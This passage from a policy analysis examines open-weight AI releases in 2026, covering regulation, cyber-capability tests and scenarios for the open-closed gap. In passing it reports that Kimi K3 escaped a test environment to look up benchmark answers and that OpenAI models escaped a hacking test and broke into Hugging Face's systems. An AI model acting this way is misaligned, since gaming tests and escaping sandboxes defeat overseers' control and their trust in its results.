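The MONITOR Act would affect open releases most directly. Liability under the SAFE AI Act could matter as much, especially if a company remains liable after someone else fine-tunes its model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and each bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

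Some developers want binding rules. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such rules would stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over a careful one. But OpenAI could also satisfy them more easily than a company that publishes its best weights, so critics can reasonably suspect a commercial motive. American rules also don't bind Moonshot. If they stopped Amazon and Meta from publishing weights, American businesses would depend even more on Chinese models, the opposite of what the Action Plan intended.

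Compulsory American approval wouldn't lower the open frontier today, because the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company. But it could block the American models most likely to raise the frontier, such as Meta's Muse Wonder. Approval would matter more if the chip rule also slowed Moonshot, because the frontier would then depend mainly on what American regulators let companies publish.

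### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before publishing a general-purpose model. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. Much of that information should already be public if the developer has released the weights and explained how to use them.

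The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", as Constantin explained when Meta was deciding what to do with Muse Spark 1.3. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

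The table shows how many training tokens would take a model over the limit, based on the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token. For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | Custom |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | Custom |
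| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | Custom |
| Reflection Beam | 23 billion | 72 trillion | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | Apache 2.0 |

Kimi is very likely over the limit, and gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly under it. Beam is harder to judge because post-training also counts toward the limit, and Reflection did a lot of it.

A model can also lose the exemption because of its licence. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that set user thresholds or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Muse Spark Open therefore probably don't qualify, whatever their size. Meta's small Muse Glimmer probably does, because it has an Apache licence. Developers who use revenue-sharing licences to help pay for large open models lose the exemption, though the paperwork it saves is minor compared with the cost of training.

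Supporters of the limit can argue that a generous licence doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Open developers can answer that they lack the control some of the duties require. A company can report incidents on its own service, but it may never hear about misuse of a downloaded copy. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but existing copies would stay in use.

None of this is likely to change what the best open-weight models can do by much, since developers outside Europe can respond by excluding Europeans. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although they could still use products that others had built with the model. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision.

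## Hacking and weapons risks as reasons to withhold weights

Governments still leave most decisions about dangerous models to the companies that build them. In 2026 those decisions were mainly about hacking, because open-weight models became much better at it within a few months. Developers have delayed releasing weights, removed some training data and added safety training. None is known to have permanently withheld, for safety reasons, a model it would otherwise have published.

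### Why danger counts for more in an open release

A company that hosts a model can watch for attacks, ban attackers and improve its filters when somebody finds a way around them, but it can do none of this for downloaded copies. Constantin recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can correct that behaviour in its own service, but not in copies that people had already downloaded.

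Safety training is a poor substitute for these controls. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such training as often easy to reverse. The safeguards in the open models AISI tested barely hindered its testing.

The same skill also helps defenders, who can use a model to find and fix flaws in their own software. A developer that withholds its weights can give defenders its best model before anyone else gets it. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare.

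### What the tests found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

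The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

A success rate of one in ten understates the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately planted way in. On a real network, several failed attempts would probably alert somebody. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

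These results were out of date within weeks. In mid-August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The table shows ExploitBench scores from Z.ai's own tests, as reported in DeepLearning.AI's analysis *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The scores for K3 and GLM-5.2 match the government testers' results.

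| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

About a month after K3's launch, GLM-5.3 had closed almost half the distance between K3 and Mythos 5.

Epoch AI then tested something closer to a real attack. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

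No government assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have come out by early December. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 64 on its hacking index. K3 had scored 41 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57.

### When an open model might reach "Critical"

In September 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. AISI's later tests support the rating. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both beat the institute's hardest simulated network. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some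 extra access, but GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it.

One can estimate when an open model will catch up by adding the current gap between open and closed models to September. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to closed models in hacking than in general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3.

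| Estimate of the gap | When an open model would match GPT-6 Astra at hacking |
|---|---|
| AISI, 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
| Epoch, 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |

Early spring 2027 is therefore a reasonable but rough guess. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The American chip rule and the new defences against distillation may also slow Chinese developers. But Epoch made its estimate before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, so the gap may already be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed models in general ability on 3 December.

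### Publishing a model with less of the dangerous skill

A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model instead of withholding the whole model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, explains that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws with more post-training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

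Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without these cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

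The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker can also make more than three attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, four or five attempts with the released model would be as good as three with the uncut version. But the released model probably can't solve some tasks however often it tries.

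On this test, K3.1 Pro would have been better at writing attacks than any other open model without the cuts, but the released version ranked just below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so it gave attackers little they didn't already have. Artificial Analysis, however, used a broader set of tests and ranked K3.1 Pro above DeepSeek's model. Moonshot hasn't published the uncut version, so nobody outside the company can repeat its comparison.

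Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is a weak limit for a company whose models trail the closed ones. It would allow Moonshot to publish a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, as long as a closed model was at least as good.

Researchers have had more success with filtering in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models resisted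 this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking because much of the danger in biology lies in specific facts, which a model can't easily work out for itself. Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming, so a model that learns to program well also learns a lot about attacking software. Even in biology, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a model with web search might find some of it. The experiment measured the models' knowledge, not whether they could help somebody make a weapon. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested.

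Alibaba made similar cuts to Qwen4-Max's training data, but Stan's account of the launch includes no comparison with an uncut version. Because the weights are closed, outsiders can't test whether further training would restore the skill. Meta relied on additional safety training for Muse Spark Open, which may discourage casual misuse but does much less against somebody willing to retrain the model.

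### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Many people worried that somebody would publish an equally capable model before those organisations had finished. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

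Lambert replied the same week, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that these fears did not justify a broad restriction on open models. He wrote that people had made similar warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that the alarm had passed both times. He estimated that running a model like Mythos would take about a hundred data-centre chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which would rule out most amateurs. Companies might also be able to fine-tune open models to secure their own software. If one country banned open models, he argued, another would build them and gain the influence that comes with them. Lambert accepted that hacking was a more tangible danger than earlier ones, and that governments might need to regulate models' hacking ability specifically.

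He also wrote on Interconnects that he didn't expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026. By October he thought GLM-5.3 had reached that level, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. His hardware estimate was also too high. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights fit on about ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights had not led to disaster by early October, when Lambert wrote that there was little public sign of change after more than a month. He argued that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trends in hacking without creating a new kind of danger. Reports of critical software flaws then became so frequent that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about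 it. The reports can support either side, because they show that serious flaws are turning up quickly and that people are finding and fixing them.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models that hack nearly as well as the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Microsoft organised an open letter in July, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. It argued that closed models are not inherently safe because outsiders can't detect some of their failures (summarised in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). That is true, but developers can at least shut closed models down.

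The people who expected an open equivalent soon were right, but Lambert has the better argument about policy, because the danger comes from one skill in the most capable models. A general ban would also take away small models that companies use for routine office work, and it would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that attackers already have.

### Has safety stopped a release?

The clearest evidence that these risks lead developers to withhold weights would be a case in which a developer that usually publishes its models expected to gain from publishing the next one but kept it closed because of a worrying test result. As of early December 2026, no such case is known.

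Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability and let selected security partners test it first. It published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay cost Z.ai little because it was selling access to the model in the meantime. Moonshot waits about as long to publish its models, apparently for commercial reasons.

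OpenAI has also delayed open models for safety reasons before eventually publishing them. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019, and in July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests.

Closed flagship models are weaker evidence that hacking and weapons risks lead developers to withhold weights. Meta cited security when it kept Muse Wonder closed, and Alibaba gave no reason for withholding Qwen4-Max, but both companies had sales to protect. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating is a strong reason not to publish its weights, but OpenAI would almost certainly have kept its best model closed anyway.

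Safety concerns have affected what developers publish more than whether they publish. If an open developer builds a model at the "Critical" level in 2027, adjustments as small as Moonshot's and Meta's probably won't make it safe to release. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would have to choose between withholding the weights for safety and releasing them as usual, unless the Chinese government, which also worries about hacking, decides for them.

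## What happens if the leading open developers stop

When a developer stops publishing weights, its users have to fall back on the next-best open model. In December 2026 the best open model comes from Moonshot and the second-best from Amazon, which had published nothing until that month. How much users would lose depends on how far apart those two models are and on how many other companies stop at the same time.

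### Removing developers one at a time

A simple way to estimate the effect of a developer stopping is to remove its models from a table of scores and look at the best model left. On the Artificial Analysis index in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46 points and Amazon's Ergo has 38. The best open models from the other developers score 35 (Tencent), 33 (DeepSeek), 32 (Z.ai), 31 (Thinking Machines), 30 (Xiaomi), 26 (Mistral), 25 (Alibaba), 18 (Reflection) and 14 (Nvidia). Meta's Muse Spark Open isn't listed, but it did worse than Ergo on every test for which Amazon reported both scores.

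| Developers removed | Best remaining model | Score | Points lost | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Ergo | 38 | 8 | 1 |
| All Chinese developers | Ergo | 38 | 8 | 1 |
| All Chinese developers and Meta | Ergo | 38 | 8 | 1 |
| All of these and Amazon | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 15 | More than 3 |

The last column shows how long ago an open model first reached the remaining score. On 27 October, the best published models had only 32 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). One of them was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published on 25 August. The first published model to pass 38 points was apparently K3.1 Pro itself, on 4 November.

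One month understates the loss, because K3.1 Pro scored well above 38. Raschka instead measured how far open models trailed closed ones, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo scored 323. A closed model had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier and Ergo's level 177 days earlier. Without Moonshot, the gap between open and closed models would grow from about three months to about six.

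If Amazon stopped too, open models would probably be seven or eight months behind closed ones. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it in late July, so closed models had reached its level by late April. K3 can't score more than 32 on the current index, which suggests that Inkling 2 Small, with 31, is at least close to K3's level.

The effect of losing leading developers changes quickly. In late October, when K3.1 Pro was on sale but its weights weren't out, DeepSeek and Z.ai shared first place, so any one developer could have stopped releasing weights without lowering the open frontier. The same was true in April, when Moonshot and Xiaomi tied at 54 points on an older version of the index and DeepSeek had 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Losing every Chinese developer in April would have mattered much more, because the best American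 model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was about 15 points behind the leaders. Western developers have since made open-weight AI much less dependent on China as a whole, but it now depends more on Moonshot, which has taken the lead.

The loss also varies a great deal by type of work. These scores come from Amazon's launch announcement.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Best other Western open model |
|---|---|---|---|
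| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9% | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 73.3% | 70.0% | 57.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 35.7% | 21.3% | 3.1% |

Losing Moonshot's models would barely affect which programming tasks open models can do, but it would remove two-fifths of the science tasks they can do. Losing Amazon's models as well would remove nearly all of those science tasks.

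The exercise has several weaknesses. It assumes that the remaining developers would have built the same models if the others had stopped, although Thinking Machines reportedly used a Kimi model to produce training data. Amazon's place in it is based on a single release. The results also depend on which version of the index is used. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed model by 3 points on the previous version and by 12 on the new one, which relies more on private tests.

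The picture is different on Agent Arena, which scores models on how real users' sessions go. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models there in November. Amazon's Ergo came only fourth, with 1,108 points, just ahead of Inkling 2 Small with 1,104 (EconoTimes, *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108*, 2026). On that ranking, Amazon would be easy to replace, and losing all the Chinese developers would probably set open models back further than losing Moonshot alone.

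### Five scenarios for the next year

The estimates below assume that closed models keep improving at the same pace. They also assume that Moonshot stays three months behind closed models, and Amazon six months behind, for as long as each company keeps building and publishing models.

| Scenario | Gap in December 2027 | Most likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 months | None needed |
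| Flagships withheld, smaller models published | 6 months if only Moonshot does it, up to 15 if everyone does | Amazon |
| Six months' extra delay | 6 months if only Moonshot does it, 9 if everyone does | Amazon |
| Licences that few resellers accept | 3 months, but only for people with their own hardware | DeepSeek |
| Chinese ban on publishing top models | 6 months or more | Amazon, possibly Meta |
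| Everyone retreats as costs rise | Up to 15 months | Nvidia or a group of users |

A developer is most likely to withhold its flagship when customers will pay for it and the developer has enough chips to serve them. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max in November. If Moonshot also withheld its flagship, Amazon's models would pass K3.1 Pro after about three months, and the gap would then be six months.

If every developer withheld its flagship, open models would improve on K3.1 Pro only once smaller models overtook it. Alibaba's best model for a single graphics card went from 20 points in August to 25 in December. At that rate, such a model would match K3.1 Pro's 46 points in about 15 months, so K3.1 Pro would still be the best open model a year from now, and its level of capability would be 15 months old. This trend is weak because it rests on only two models, and medium-sized models such as DeepSeek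 V4.1 Flash might catch up sooner. Small models would still be useful for repetitive work. *What comes next with open models* recommends that they specialise in it, and argues that they can do it ten times faster and a hundred times more cheaply than the best closed models.

DeepSeek may be preparing to withhold some of its models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to the outlet's report on a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sets three tiers for releases and compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and the best systems worldwide. The document allows publication in the first tier under certain conditions. If the higher tiers rule out publication, DeepSeek would withhold the models that could surpass the best open-weight ones.

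A developer could delay longer because of a government review or because it wants more time as the only seller. Meta waited about two months before publishing Muse Spark 1.2. If Moonshot added two months to its current delay, the gap would grow from three months to five. Once the extra delay passed three months, Amazon's models would come out first, and further waiting by Moonshot would not widen the gap. The gap could exceed six months only if both companies delayed.

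Companies could lose access to the best open models even if the weights can still be downloaded. Most companies can't run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, so they can use only the models that hosts will rent them. They could lose access if the large clouds refused to pay Moonshot's share. The nearest precedent is Mistral's restrictive 2024 licence for Codestral. If hosts rejected both Moonshot's and Amazon's terms, many customers would turn to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has an MIT licence and scores 13 points less than K3.1 Pro. Those customers would lose more than if Moonshot disappeared but Ergo stayed easy to rent.

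China would most likely ban open releases after a model showed exceptional hacking ability. The nearest precedent is its 2025 restriction on exports of battery technology. The ban might exempt models below the top rank, so DeepSeek and others could keep publishing smaller ones. If Amazon's successors to Ergo became the leading open models, the gap would be six months, or longer if Western developers had to work without the Chinese research they now use. Meta might take the lead instead by publishing Muse Wonder, which is currently closed. Franzen reported, however, that K3.1 Pro scored higher than Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index in October.

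The worst case is that all the leading open developers stop at once, which could happen if training costs kept rising and investors stopped paying for models that anyone can download. There is only a partial precedent, in early 2024, when Mistral and Z.ai both stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models, but Meta published Llama 3.1 that summer. If every leading developer stopped, K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model and fall a month further behind each month, leaving it 15 months behind after a year. Nvidia would have the strongest reason to step in, since its chip sales would suffer if a few closed developers became its only large customers.

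### What lasts and what wears out

Published weights don't deteriorate, so a hospital that uses K3.1 Pro to summarise patient records today could get the same summaries from the same file in 2030 if it had somewhere to run the model. 问舟 puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes in a heavily compressed form. Hosts will stop offering an old model when too few customers pay for it.

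Other people can also keep improving the weights. Moonshot showed how much post-training can achieve when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Franzen lists independent scores for both models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
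| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% |

The extra training made the model far better at carrying out long tasks and only slightly better at answering hard questions. If the leading open developers stopped releasing models, a company with good post-training methods could probably make similar improvements to K3.1 Pro for a while, which is why 15 months is an upper limit. The company would need a lot of computing power and skill. Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of subject areas at once and replaced some of its internal layers.

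The models' knowledge goes out of date first. A model trained in 2026 can't know about a tax law or a programming library from 2027 unless somebody gives it the text or trains it further. Web search solves much of this problem for individual facts, but it helps less when a whole field changes, because the model has to read the new material again for each question.

If developers stop releasing open models, the existing ones will become less competitive as newer closed models improve, but they will keep their abilities. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. That overstates the case against R1, but if open releases had stopped after it, the available open models would have been of little use for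 programming. If releases stop now, companies will still have open models that can do a lot of paid work.

Those models would also continue to limit what closed developers can charge for the same work. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the limit would apply to a shrinking share of the market as customers moved to tasks only newer models can do.

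The biggest loss would be the exchange of methods and data. If five developers each find and publish two useful improvements a year, each can use all ten. If they stop publishing, each has only its own two and must rediscover the other eight or do without. Developers could still learn from closed models, but *What comes next with open models* argues that copying them is getting harder. Training an agent now depends most on the practice tasks and the simulated computers it works in, which customers of a closed model never see.

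### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert thinks that in the long run, more companies will probably publish small open models, while fewer will publish large ones near the frontier. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (2026), an essay he wrote in April after talking to the Stanford professor Percy Liang, gives two reasons. Training costs are rising from millions of dollars to billions, and as models improve, a company gives up more revenue by publishing its best one instead of selling it.

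Meanwhile, he argued, more businesses will come to depend on open models and will worry about where the next one will come from. They could form a consortium in which each pays a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of training a model, much less than training their own. Members could influence decisions such as the size of the models and get them early. He called such a consortium "the only long-term stable path" to well-funded open models near the frontier.

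Lambert admitted his instinct was that the idea would fail, because training a model takes focus and a consortium has to please many members. Another problem is that companies could get the model without joining. If a model costs $2 billion and 50 companies split the bill, each pays $40 million. A 51st company can wait a few weeks and download it for free. If ten members do the same, the other 40 have to pay $50 million each, which gives them more reason to leave.

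Events since April have gone against some of his forecasts. More companies now publish large open models. Reflection, Thinking Machines and Amazon have released their first, and Meta and Mistral have released new ones. He had written in March that Nvidia had a great reason to be open and that no other company obviously did, but Amazon turned out to have a similar reason, because it rents out computers. Moonshot, which he had called precarious, was worth about $50 billion by October.

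He was right about other things. He thought Meta might publish again, and it did. Alibaba's decision to close its flagship model fits his account of what happens when a model becomes worth selling. As he predicted, Reflection released a large model, Beam, but it is too weak to challenge the leading Chinese ones. He expected Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to show signs of financial trouble "in the coming years", and eight months is too short to refute that, especially while investors still pay for much of the training.

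No consortium of the kind Lambert described appears to have formed by early December. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is the closest, but Lambert regards it as one rich company's attempt to get the idea started. He gave three reasons Nvidia might pull back: its models could compete too well with its largest customers, its chip profits could shrink, or its models could become so good that it would rather not release them.

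Revenue-sharing licences may be a better answer to the same problem. When a host pays Moonshot a share of its Kimi sales, the cost of training falls on the model's users in proportion to their use, and nobody has to join anything in advance. But this only works if hosts accept the terms, and the largest clouds apparently haven't.

### Models from non-profits and governments

A few developers publish models without needing to make money from them. Ai2, a research institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the Olmo models. Liang leads the Marin project. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. All three publish their training data and code as well as their weights, and Marin also publishes its experiments while they are still running.

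Their budgets are tiny compared with those of the leading companies. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 a combined $152 million over five years to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year. Reflection spends that much on rented computing in six days, and its model is still far behind the frontier. Ai2 has other income, but not enough to close the gap. The Swiss programme behind Apertus started with about 20 million francs and 10 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. Marin runs largely on donated Google chips, so it has no comparable budget.

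A government with a large supercomputer could handle the main training run for a model like Kimi K3. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3, it needed between three and four times as many operations as Apertus. Post-training, failed experiments and researchers' salaries would be harder to pay for, and a public institute would have to compete for staff with companies that offer shares.

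Interconnects reported in April that cost had begun to push non-profits out of the race to build the largest models, and that prominent people had left Ai2. Non-profits therefore couldn't replace Moonshot or Amazon, but their fully open models could preserve some of what would be lost if the leading developers stopped, because anyone can study such models to learn how they were built. Researchers who study how language models work internally are already among the heaviest users of Olmo.

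### Whether release policy matters much

Some evidence suggests that which companies publish open models makes little difference. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks in June and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, since about mid-2024. He also drew a trend line through the main Artificial Analysis index that showed the gap closing on 3 December 2026. He warned readers not to trust that trend line, and Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

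Over those years the leading open developers changed completely, but the gap between open and closed models changed little. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models when Meta published it in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The three developers had different licences, motives and ways of making money, and Meta had stopped publishing its best models by the time K3 came out.

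On this view, the gap depends on how much computing power it takes to catch up. Once a closed developer has shown that something is possible, other companies can usually do it more cheaply a few months later. Several get there at about the same time, and an open model appears as long as one of them wants the attention or customers that publishing brings. If one company stops publishing, another takes its place. American restrictions on rented chips should therefore affect open models more than any company's decision to stop publishing. A six-month delay to Moonshot's next flagship, with no change in its release policy, would be good evidence for this view.

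Computing power can't fully explain the gap, though. DeepSeek has about a tenth as many chips as the leading American developers, yet its best models have trailed theirs by only months. *What comes next with open models* describes Lambert and many other analysts as bewildered that the gap isn't bigger. The flat average gap may also be less reliable than it looks. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one set of tests shouldn't be used to judge all past models. A five-month lag on exam questions in 2024 may be a very different disadvantage from a five-month lag on office work in 2026.

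A stable gap also shows only that some developer has always been willing to publish. The developers who replaced Meta had their own reasons to publish, and a rise in costs or a worldwide safety scare could affect all of them at once. In April, three Chinese companies were so close in capability that any one of them could have stopped publishing with no noticeable effect. In December, losing Moonshot would set open models back about three months.

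Release decisions can also raise the open-weight frontier much faster than more computing power can. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-6 Astra tomorrow, which is unlikely, the best open-weight score would rise from 46 to 57 without anyone training a new model.
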